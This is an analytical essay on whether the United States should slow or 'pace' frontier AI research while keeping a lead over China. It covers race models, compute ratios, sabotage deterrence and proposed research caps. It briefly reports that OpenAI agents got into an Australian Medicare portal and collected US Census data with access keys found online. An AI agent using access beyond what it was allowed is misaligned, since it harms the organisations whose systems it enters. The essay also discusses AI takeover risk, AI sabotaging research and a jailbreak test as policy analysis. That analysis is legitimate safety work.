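*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competitors who differ in ability and choose how much caution to give up, whereas the two-player game treats racing as a yes-or-no choice between equals. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winning AI is safe equals the winner's *s*. If it is unsafe, it causes a disaster for everyone.

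A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and when *e* = 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger. Suppose capabilities lie between 0 and 1, enmity is 1, and no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Two teams will each choose a safety level of one half, so the probability of disaster is 50%. With four teams, it is 75%. If there are two teams and enmity is only one half, both take full precautions and the risk disappears.

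Surprisingly, disaster becomes more likely when the same two teams know both capabilities. With an enmity of 1, its probability rises from 50% to an average of 67%, and with an enmity of one half, it rises from zero to about 42%. When a team knows neither capability, cutting safety a little only slightly improves its chance of winning and makes disaster more likely. But a team that knows it is just behind also knows exactly how much caution it must give up to win. The leader knows this too, and must cut its own safety until overtaking is no longer worthwhile for the team behind.

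Taken literally, this result counts against measuring the lead, since CAISI's comparisons give both countries some of the knowledge that makes the race in the model more dangerous. But the result rests on the strong assumptions that the teams play once, the winner takes everything, and nobody can make an agreement. The teams also learn each other's capabilities but cannot inspect each other's precautions or adjust their own in response. Verification in a pacing arrangement is meant to let them do both. And rivals can hardly avoid learning about each other's capabilities when companies sell their models to the public. The narrower practical lesson is that telling rivals how close they are, without also giving them a way to check each other's precautions, could make both less careful.

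The model also supports the case for a larger lead. When capabilities are known, a close race is more dangerous because the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader who is 0.2 ahead has a safety level of only 0.2, while one who is 0.8 ahead has a safety level of 0.8.

### A lead as time for caution

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects automated AI research to set off an "intelligence explosion" that takes models from roughly human level to far beyond it within a year or so. During that time, the leading country may need to stop for six months to check that it can control its systems, or move a large share of its compute from capabilities to alignment, the work of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. He calls this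 "cashing in" part of the lead. He argues that a country two years ahead can do this, while one two months ahead would fear losing everything and keep racing.

He thinks a safety treaty between close rivals is unrealistic because the gain from cheating would be too large. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals safely because each kept thousands of weapons, so a secret programme to build a few more would have changed little. An agreement to keep no weapons would have been unstable, since whoever secretly built a few would have had an enormous advantage. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, he argues, a pacing agreement resembles an agreement to keep no weapons. In terms of the two-player game, he believes *V* is very large.

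His alternative is for the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would get a guarantee of non-interference and a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. China would accept because it would know it could not win.

Anthropic holds a milder version of this view in its 2026 paper, which compares two scenarios for 2028. In one, tighter controls and action against distillation have given democracies a commanding lead. In the other, Chinese developers are close behind or ahead. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety but thinks the talks are most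 likely to succeed if America has a large lead.

Anthropic also argues that the more careful country should lead. It cites a finding that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations, and that none had disclosed results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When CAISI tested models with a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests to get around safeguards), a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These figures are a good reason to want stronger safeguards in Chinese models, but they are weaker evidence about which country would take more care with superintelligence, since resisting jailbreaks and controlling a system that improves itself are different problems.

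In May, Bessent said that the American lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails, as Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. This gives some support to the claim that a lead encourages talks, but Bessent had a strong incentive to say so, and later events fit his explanation only loosely. Kimi K3 made the lead look smaller in July, yet by September the two governments were discussing more than they had in May. Shared worry about dangerous models could explain that equally well. The lead has not yet produced any restraint either. The dialogue covers testing practices and serious incidents, but neither country has committed to slowing down, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

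In the two-player game, suppose that the United States is far enough ahead to notice Chinese cheating and speed up again before it has lost more than half of *V*. Its fear threshold then doubles from 10 to 20, because it now loses only half as much by pacing while China races. At *V* = 12 the United States would pace whatever it expected China to do, so it would not need to trust China. China, knowing this, would do best to pace as well. But the temptation threshold is still 15, so a leader who thinks the prize is worth 30 will race however safe its position. The lead also does nothing to reassure China, which has no such protection if the United States cheats.

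### Has anyone spent a lead on safety?

The argument for a lead depends on the leader using some of it for caution. Companies have occasionally done so. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

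The clearest recent case is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. For about five months, until Zhipu's open-weight model matched it, defenders had a tool that most attackers did not. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese state would have had first access.

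In both cases, though, Anthropic used its lead only to delay a release, which sacrifices much less than slowing the development of its next model would. OpenAI did pause training after the Hugging Face break-in, but that was a short pause by one company, very different from the six months Aschenbrenner has in mind.

The lead over China also doesn't belong to any one company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may all be months ahead of the best Chinese developer but within weeks of each other. If so, none of them can use the national lead to slow down for safety without losing its own place. Only the government, or the companies acting together, could decide to use it that way. The present government says the US must keep the lead because so much depends on it. That reasoning sets no limit on how large the lead should be, since it would justify keeping a two-year lead as readily as an eight-month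 one.

The Manhattan Project is a similar example of a government not using its lead to slow down. American scientists began work on the bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near doing so, which meant the American lead was far larger than anyone had assumed. The project still continued at full speed, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving it on moral grounds.

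The American nuclear monopoly did not produce an agreement either. In 1946 Washington proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities and the United States would give up its weapons only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. Aschenbrenner cites the nuclear non-proliferation regime as proof that a leader can enforce safety rules, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, when both superpowers had large arsenals and a common interest in keeping such weapons from others. The first agreement to limit their own long-range missiles followed in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. This is only one technology, and AI may develop differently, but the example better fits the idea that rivals bargain when they are nearly equal than the idea that the weaker one gives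 in.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed that countries can fail to reach a deal that would suit both if one of them expects to become much stronger and cannot commit itself to keeping its word later. China may refuse Aschenbrenner's offer for this reason. If superintelligence brings complete military dominance, as he believes, China would be relying on a promise of non-interference that it could never enforce. The more decisive the American lead, the less reason China would have to trust the promise, unless the deal gave it some lasting means of protecting itself.

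### Would a large lead provoke sabotage?

A country that expects to lose and doesn't trust the winner's promises might try to stop the winner. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, build a theory of deterrence on this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state on the verge of superintelligence may succeed and dominate its rivals, or may lose control of a system that endangers everyone, so rivals have a strong reason to intervene before it gets there.

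Rival powers could begin by spying and then secretly sabotage training runs. If that failed, they could openly attack data centres or their power supplies with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, missiles. Data centres are large, hard to hide, and much easier to damage than to protect. Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that no great power can count on a rush to superintelligence succeeding, because the others would disable the project. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the major powers. They warn against a crash programme to build superintelligence first, because it would provoke the attacks it was meant to make irrelevant.

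They want the United States to stay competitive, and they support chip controls and a stronger domestic chip industry, but they object to a bid for lasting dominance. Aschenbrenner also predicts that rivals will have a strong incentive to disable superintelligence clusters before one country gains a permanent lead. But he concludes that the United States should get far enough ahead for its rivals to give up. Getting that far ahead would take the United States through the period when its rivals are most afraid and can still try to stop it.

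In the two-player game, sabotage reduces the value of racing alone. If *V* is 28 and a rival has an even chance of destroying the advantage before it is worth anything, the advantage is worth only 14 on average, and mutual pacing becomes possible for countries that trust each other enough. A country that protects its data centres against foreign agents weakens this deterrent, because its lead becomes safer and racing more attractive. Yet leaving frontier models easy to steal would be reckless, because criminals and less cautious governments could take them too.

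This kind of deterrence is less reliable than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but automated AI research looks much like ordinary computing from the outside, so a rival might strike a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late. A developer could also limit the damage from an attack by spreading its work over many sites and keeping copies of its models. Even successful sabotage may only delay a programme. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed by experts to the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran repaired the damage and carried on. An open attack between the United States and China would be far riskier, because either could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran could not.

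Covert sabotage is easier to imagine. IFP thinks skilled state hackers can steal frontier model weights, and anyone with that much access might also be able to corrupt a training run. Nobody knows how either government would react if it discovered sabotage. The threat of sabotage seems real enough to count against any plan that requires a decisive lead, but it is too uncertain to replace an agreement.

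### Is it a race at all?

Some writers reject the assumption behind most of this argument, that the US and China are in a race worth winning. One objection is that the winner may gain nothing. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace argued that if advanced AI is likely to destroy whoever builds it, hurrying to build it first is no more rational than competing to be the first off a cliff. Lynch made much the same point to Bessent. The objection is only as strong as the belief that the technology will be uncontrollable, which Bessent clearly does not hold.

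Another objection is that the competition may have no finish line. Anthropic warns that the word "race" gives the false impression that one side will conclusively win. It describes a continuing contest over the quality of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad and each country's political stability. If that is right, being a few months behind at any one moment matters less, *V* is smaller, and pacing is easier to agree on. But Anthropic also warns that the chance to secure a lead will soon pass. The two claims are compatible only if automated AI research turns a small lead into a lasting one, which a pacing arrangement would try to prevent.

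A third group doubts that China is running the same race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese national drive to be first to superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could create one. Beijing's "AI+" programme to bring AI into the whole economy suggests that it cares at least as much about using AI as about having the best model. But Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with far less compute, and Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. Whatever the government's aim, those companies could keep racing if American companies stopped.

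The game also works when the two countries value winning differently. If China puts *V* at 8 and the United States puts it at 30, China will pace and the United States will race, whatever the other does. The United States will then be racing alone, at a 20% risk of catastrophe instead of 5%. If it wrongly believes that China also puts *V* at 30, it will think it is racing in self-defence. Better intelligence about China's aims would correct that belief, but with *V* at 30 the United States would still gain by racing. For it to pace, it would also have to value winning less or fear catastrophe more.

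## Could the United States slow its own frontier and stay ahead?

At a public event on 8 September 2026, Bessent said that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Even if he is right and Beijing agrees to nothing, the United States might still be able to slow its own developers and stay ahead. That depends on how much faster its laboratories work than China's, and on how much of China's progress comes from copying them.

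### Forethought's argument from compute

In his October paper for Forethought, Parrack accepts that pacing would make AI safer and asks only whether any harm to American national security would be tolerable. He thinks it would be, because he considers the real American advantage to be a multiyear lead in compute, not the few months by which American models are ahead. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had already made a similar point.

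Parrack puts the national compute ratio at 9 to 1, close to IFP's figure. For research, the ratio between individual laboratories matters more, because American companies don't share their chips. Parrack estimates that a leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and does research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The extra compute lets it run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. Its research isn't 3.5 times as fast because some steps have to wait for the results of others.

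Parrack gives no formula, but his two laboratory figures are enough to derive one. If research speed grows as compute to the power *a*, then

3.5^*a* = 1.9, so *a* = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51.

Speed therefore grows roughly as the square root of compute, so a laboratory needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. The US laboratory has 3.5 times its rival's compute and could match the rival's speed with about 29% of it. If it used twice as much compute as the rival, or about 57% of its total, it would go about 1.4 times as fast as the rival. It would have 43% left for safety research, security or paying customers, and would lose only about a quarter of its full speed. Parrack suggests using about twice as much compute as China does and expects the US lead to grow even then.

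Compute also runs AI workers. Parrack argues that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many of these workers, enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. He also gives a figure of 17 to 1, which one can reconstruct as the ratio of compute left over after research. If China has 1 unit of compute to the United States' 9 and uses half a unit for research, and one US laboratory matches that, the United States has 8.5 units left and China has 0.5. If three US laboratories each match it, the ratio is 15 to 1.

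But chips only determine how many AI workers a country could run. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander expects China to do best at applying AI. China already leads in much of advanced manufacturing, and its government can override worries about job losses. A weaker model that runs factories and drones may do more for a country than a better one that mostly answers questions.

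Parrack also thinks that pacing might cause no net slowdown, because accidents delay developers too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Its agents also got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal and collected US Census data with access keys they had found online, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. But a laboratory that cut its research compute to 57% would avoid a net slowdown only if pacing prevented about three months of setbacks a year. That is possible given OpenAI's record, but limiting compute would not by itself prevent mistakes like the unsolvable tasks behind the Hugging Face attack.

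### Slowing America would also slow China

In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argued that American pacing would also slow China. Chinese developers distill American models and use methods that American researchers discover, so a US slowdown would leave them with weaker models to distill and less worth stealing. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, although it puts the raw US lead at 4 to 8 months. These estimates imply that, during a halt, China would progress at between one-third and two-thirds of its present speed.

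The essay *America First* suggests that if Chinese progress follows American progress closely enough, the United States could slow the world's frontier without a treaty. Its author admits this is speculation and would like someone to measure how much each foreign release depends on American models.

Copying is also a problem for Parrack's calculation, because a rival that copies can move faster than its own research would allow. If the leading US laboratory worked 1.9 times as fast and nobody copied, its lead would grow by more than 5 months a year. The US lead has actually averaged about 7 months since 2023 and has not grown steadily. This may be partly because AI has only recently begun to do much of the research, so compute used to add less speed, but copying probably explains much of the rest.

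A rough model can combine the two arguments. Measure the lead *L* in months of progress at the US laboratory's full speed. Each month the US laboratory advances by *u*, which is 1 at full speed. Its Chinese rival advances by 1/1.9, or about 0.53, through its own research and by *kL* through copying, since a larger gap leaves more to copy. The lead then changes each month by

*u* − 0.53 − *kL*.

If the lead stays at 8 months while the US laboratory works at full speed, *k* must be about 0.059, so nearly half of the rival's progress comes from copying. The table shows the lead after a year of pacing for this value of *k* and for half of it.

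| Share of US laboratory's research compute still in use | Speed (full speed = 1) | Lead after a year | Lead after a year if copying halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 8 months | 10 months |
| 57% | 0.74 | 6 months | 8 months |
| 29% | 0.53 | 4 months | 6 months |
| 0% | 0 | none | almost none |

At the present rate of copying, the lead shrinks whenever the US laboratory slows down, so it would grow as Parrack expects only if copying were made harder. If the laboratory halts, its lead lasts about 11 months, close to the AI Futures Project's estimate. The model leaves out the theft of a whole AI model at once and any further acceleration from automated AI research.

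The AI Futures Project thinks that domestic pacing can buy at most about a year, which may not be enough. In an example with invented numbers, it supposes that going at full speed from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts brings a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that careful regulation that still kept the United States ahead would reduce this to about 40%.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, another AI Futures Project proposal, estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. In their sample disclosure, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. A 15% cap would leave it 23% of its present research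 compute, less than the 29% it needs to match its Chinese rival's own research. By Parrack's figures, then, safety advocates want a deeper slowdown than the company could make while still matching that research.

### Time to secure the laboratories

If copying fell by half, a US laboratory could keep its 8-month lead with 57% of its research compute. Parrack and the AI Futures Project both want to use the time gained by pacing to improve security, because a lead is usable only while rivals lack the model. If spies copy a new model's weights a week after training ends, its developer has a usable lead of one week, however many months of research went into it. The AI Futures Project warns that racing to superhuman AI could give China the same capabilities right after American companies get them. Slowing capabilities while quickly improving security could leave the United States further ahead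 once such systems exist.

The slowdown must be deep enough that a laboratory can secure its model weights before it finishes a model that can automate AI research. Suppose it needs 18 months to protect the weights against state hackers and, at full speed, would take 12 months to build the model. With 57% of its research compute, it would finish the model in about 16 months, still before the defences were ready. With 29%, it would take about 23 months, which leaves enough time for the defences.

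Extra time helps protect model weights only if someone uses it to improve security. Parrack writes that the laboratories are not on course to keep out a state attacker and would probably need help to do so. Some safety rules already push them toward better security. Astral Codex Ten points out, for example, that California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how they secure unreleased weights.

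### Where the argument could fail

Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States couldn't. His 3.5 to 1 ratio compares single companies, so a Chinese project that combined many companies' chips would be a much stronger rival. If the largest US laboratory had a fifth of American compute, it would have 1.8 times as much compute as all of China, but it would work only about 1.3 times as fast as a project with every AI chip in China. With a tenth of American compute, it would be slightly slower than that project. But the project would take chips from every other Chinese user, including the industries Beijing wants to equip with AI, and those users would notice.

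The United States could also respond by pooling its own compute. The AI Futures Project mentions the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over private industry, as one way to control the supply. If both countries pooled all their compute, the ratio would be 9 to 1 again and the American project would work about three times as fast. The main danger would be in the months before Washington noticed and reacted.

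A failure of export controls would do more lasting damage. If the compute ratio between leading US and Chinese laboratories changes in proportion to the national ratio, the leading US laboratory loses its advantage once the national ratio falls from 9 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1. Astral Codex Ten, using IFP's projections, reports that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling and 10 times as much with it. Direct sales of a powerful Nvidia chip, which the administration was considering at the time, would reduce that advantage to about 2 to 1.

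Restricted chips already reach China despite US export controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips. That is roughly 750,000 to 1 million chips, at 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each including cooling and networking. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group expects future policy to fall between strict enforcement and trading the controls away in deals with China.

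With a compute advantage of 2 to 1, however, the US laboratory would be slower than its rival even at full speed, so racing would not preserve the lead either. This supports Alexander's view that chip policy matters far more than safety rules. He estimated that the rules under discussion in 2025, mostly on testing and disclosure, would add 1 to 2% to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold. His estimate doesn't apply to pacing, since a limit that leaves a laboratory 57% of its research compute takes away 43%. Whoever set such a limit would have to loosen it if more chips reached China.

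Washington could also misjudge the size of the US lead. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at only two to three months and doubts that denying China compute will preserve it. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the lead at six to nine months and says the United States has seven times China's compute. CAISI's private tests make the longer estimate more believable, but China could have models it hasn't shown to anyone.

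A halt would be the riskiest choice if the gap were small. In the rough model, if the United States halts with a lead of two and a half months, China catches up in less than four months. A partial slowdown leaves more room for error. A laboratory that aims to use twice as much compute as its rival will still match the rival's research if the rival has twice as many chips as expected.

Others fear that the United States could never regain a lost lead. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, writes that during the Cold War the United States could always close a missile gap by speeding up production. He thinks self-improving AI is different and quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who argues that AI can keep improving so fast that a country that falls behind never catches up.

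The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Pacing leaves the chips in place, and companies could move them back from serving customers to research. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, similarly distinguishes pacing from a halt. He thinks halting and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder, but he uses "pacing" to mean choosing a speed, which can go up as well as down. Acceleration would still take time, because the US government would have to recognize the threat and decide to act, and a large training run can take months.

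Parrack's figures also show when Brose would be right. At full speed the US laboratory is 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese rival with equally good models, so it could catch up after falling behind unless better models made the rival's research more than 1.9 times as productive. Such a gain becomes more likely as AI takes over the last human steps in research. Slowing alone before then would therefore put the US lead at less risk, but the AI Futures Project thinks the extra time would do most for safety late in the process, when the risks are greater and more capable AI can help with safety research.

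Research speed also depends on technique, and *America First* credits Chinese laboratories with several techniques that have become central to American models. If a Chinese team worked 20% faster than its US rival on the same compute, the US team would need 1.2², or 1.44, times the Chinese team's compute to keep up. That would take 41% of the US team's compute, up from 29% if the two teams were equally efficient. If the Chinese team were 50% faster, it would take 64%.

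An advantage that large seems unlikely. Astral Codex Ten finds Chinese models no more compute-efficient than American ones. The Hoover Institution article adds that American laboratories earn far more revenue and attract many Chinese researchers with higher salaries and more compute. Pacing could weaken this attraction if it left ambitious researchers with fewer chips.

### What Washington has restricted so far

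The federal government has restricted the release of some American models but not the research that produces them. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets officials examine certain models in the 30 days before release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, 新华网. Officials then acted against individual models before working out the details.

A sudden export control made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 for several weeks. Jordan Schneider of the podcast ChinaTalk said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called the administration about ways around the model's safeguards, but that the reasons for the order were still unclear. OpenAI later agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6.

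The White House explained its testing framework to companies on 4 August. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. That probably includes models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not those from Meta or SpaceX. Companies submit models voluntarily, although executives said bypassing the review would be risky. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration had not published the framework by September. The Center for American Progress calls it a secret, de facto licensing system.

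Open-weight models, including Chinese ones, are exempt from review, according to 观察者网's summary of a Bloomberg story. Amodei had called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models, but almost the entire American technology industry opposed him. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies had signed a letter asking policymakers not to restrict open-weight models too early. 新华网 reports that exempt models might still face review if their capabilities improve sharply.

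As a result, the Center for American Progress points out that Chinese models face far fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones do. The exemption has some practical justification, because the US government can't delay a release in China, and CAISI can test open weights once a developer publishes them. But an American company may have to hold back a model while its customers download a Chinese one.

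Federal policy can delay deployment while research continues at full speed, which is nearly the opposite of what Parrack recommends. He would limit research and let companies keep deploying AI, which would preserve their revenue and the nine-to-one advantage in AI workers. Delaying deployment may still protect the US lead in one respect, since Chinese developers can't distill a model they can't use. The closest thing to a limit on research is voluntary. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic already follows an early version of the speed limit that Amodei wants Congress to place on self-improving AI.

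## What could a pacing arrangement limit, and whose lead would it preserve?

A limit on AI research has to apply to something that outsiders can measure, such as the compute a company uses for research or the age of the models it uses to assist that research. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four kinds of limit for the United States, and it thinks similar ones would suit an international arrangement. IFP proposed another, which would take effect only once AI research became dangerous. The effect on the American lead would differ from limit to limit and would depend greatly on whether governments set them as amounts, shares or ratios.

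### Equal amounts, equal shares and fixed ratios

Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10, and each country puts all the research compute it is allowed into one project. Some years later, China has built enough chips to have 50 units. The table shows each country's research compute under each kind of cap.

| | Now (US 100, China 10) | Later (US 100, China 50) |
|---|---|---|
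| **No cap** | 100 and 10 (10 to 1) | 100 and 50 (2 to 1) |
| **Equal amount: 5 units each** | 5 and 5 (1 to 1) | 5 and 5 (1 to 1) |
| **Equal share: 5% each** | 5 and 0.5 (10 to 1) | 5 and 2.5 (2 to 1) |
| **Fixed ratio of 10 to 1, US limit of 5** | 5 and 0.5 (10 to 1) | 5 and 0.5 (10 to 1) |

Holding both countries to the same amount of research compute would immediately remove the American lead, while a limit above China's current level would remove only part of it. If the United States has 100 units and China has 10, a limit of 20 units each would make the United States give up 80 and China none, reducing the American lead from 10 to 1 to 2 to 1.

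An equal share keeps the ratio at 10 to 1 for now, but the lead shrinks when China builds more chips, so the United States would still depend on export controls. A fixed ratio keeps the lead whatever China builds, but China would then gain nothing in frontier research from making more chips and might well refuse the arrangement. The two governments could also agree on something in between, such as 2 to 1.

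Parrack's figures imply that research speed grows roughly as the square root of compute. If the American project had 10 times as much compute as the Chinese one, it would be about 3.2 times as fast, and with twice as much it would be 1.4 times as fast. None of the three caps limits the compute used to serve customers, so the United States could still run many more AI workers than China.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detailed treaty that would set the same limits for the United States and China. The two countries would lead a coalition that restricts dangerous research and bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 20 times as much for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Either country could easily do a run of the permitted size, so America's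 extra chips would no longer help it train a better model. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concede that the agreement would give up the US technological lead, but they accept this because they think superintelligence built too early could cause human extinction.

### A temporary halt

The simplest limit is a ban on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The AI Futures Project suggests enforcing it by requiring companies to use as much of their compute as they can to serve outside customers and to leave the rest idle. Auditors would not have to judge which research is acceptable, so the government could start enforcing the ban almost immediately. The group sees the ban as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume.

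Companies could still prepare training data during a halt and use it as soon as the halt ended. Their engineers could also keep finding ways to run existing models on fewer chips.

The group estimates that the US lead would last about a year if only the United States halted. If both countries halted, the capability gap would stay roughly the same, because Chinese developers would have to train new models to distill American ones, and the halt would forbid that. The United States would keep the better models and most of the chips to run them. A theft of model weights could still close the gap almost immediately, and a halt alone would not prevent one.

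### Shares of compute

A less drastic limit lets each company continue training with a small part of its compute. In the AI Futures Project's example, a company must use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable.

Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check these shares. They would also have to check that the customers are genuine. Otherwise a company could sell computing time to a friendly firm, have it generate training data, and buy the data back. To prevent this, the group would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on data from their customers.

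If companies must publish their safety research, auditors don't have to judge whether each project is really for safety. That is hard to judge because much research makes a model both safer and more capable, and a company knows far better than a regulator what a project is for. With publication, a company that secretly works on capabilities pays for research that also benefits its competitors. The drawback is that researchers may avoid using their company's best unpublished methods, which makes the safety work less relevant to frontier models. The group would start with a 5% share for safety and raise it to 25% once the publication rules worked. Even then, the group assumes that safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would.

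If the United States adopted these shares alone, it would probably lose its lead, though more slowly than under a halt. In Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute, so limiting that research to 5% would leave it about 8% of its present compute. By the square-root rule, the company's research would run at about 28% of its present speed, roughly half as fast as its Chinese rival's could without copying anything. In the rough model that also counts copying, an 8-month lead would last about 18 months.

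If both countries adopted the same shares, both would slow by about the same factor. If copying continued at its present rate, it would still shrink the lead from 8 months' worth of progress to about 5 within a year. But distillation also takes compute, so the limit would probably slow copying too.

Larsen and Dean's 15% cap is looser. An independent auditor would verify each company's regular disclosures of how it uses its compute. In one of their illustrations, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. The company could earn more from its existing models if enough customers wanted them.

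### Only older models for AI research

Another AI Futures Project proposal would limit which AI systems can help with research. A company could use a model for AI research only once at least nine months had passed since the model finished training. The company could still train new models of any size and sell them immediately. The public would then get each new model before its developer could use it for research, reversing the gap between internal and public models that worries IFP. The rule would also delay when AI systems become capable enough to sabotage research or train their successors to serve their own aims.

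The slowdown would be small while people still do much of the research and large once AI does nearly all of it. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development might accept the rule, because if they are right, it will slow progress only slightly.

Auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research. Designing a training run clearly counts, unlike fixing the company's billing system, but a tool that sorts data may serve both research and other work. The group would like to exempt safety research and monitoring, but only if companies can't use the exemptions to cheat.

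With an American lead of about 8 months, a nine-month-old American model is roughly as good as the newest Chinese one. If only the United States adopted the rule, its researchers would lose their advantage in AI tools but keep their advantage in compute. Parrack estimates that a leading US laboratory is 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart when both have equally capable models, as they roughly would in this case. If both countries adopted the rule, the United States would keep both advantages unless Chinese laboratories found a way to use older American models. Otherwise, they would have to use their own nine-month-old models, which would be about 17 months behind the frontier.

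In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a shorter wait as his speed limit on self-improving AI. As Lifland quotes him, developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen the period substantially. The wait would reduce the American advantage in research tools by only two or three months, but it would also slow AI progress only a little. Lifland's modelling finds that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, under the generous assumptions that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

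### A ceiling on risk

Compute shares and waiting periods slow safe and dangerous research alike. In August the AI Futures Project thought the ideal rule would limit the danger directly. Several outside assessors would have employee-level access at every frontier company. Each would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover or a similar catastrophe. The government would average the estimates for each company, keeping each assessor's weight the same across companies, and require the average to stay below a ceiling such as 1% a month. A company could then go faster by becoming safer, for example by choosing a less efficient training method that makes a model's reasoning easier to follow.

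In the group's example, three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, which makes 54 chances of disaster. If the risks are independent, the total is

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 0.42,

or 42%, close to the roughly 40% that the group gives. The total would be lower if the companies tended to fail together, for instance because they all relied on the same flawed method. If they always failed together, it would be 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or about 17%. The group itself calls the 1% ceiling enormously high. It compares the ceiling with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Spread over the hours of a month, 1% is about 14,000 times that rate.

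A monthly ceiling also allows more total risk the longer development takes. If pacing stretched the 18 months to 36 and each company still ran a 1% risk every month, the total would rise to 66%. If an international arrangement covered six companies for ten years, each company's monthly risk would have to stay below about 1 in 72,000 to keep the total at 1%. Nobody can measure the risk from an AI company that finely. METR's assessment of frontier companies draws on internal information but contains no numerical risk estimates.

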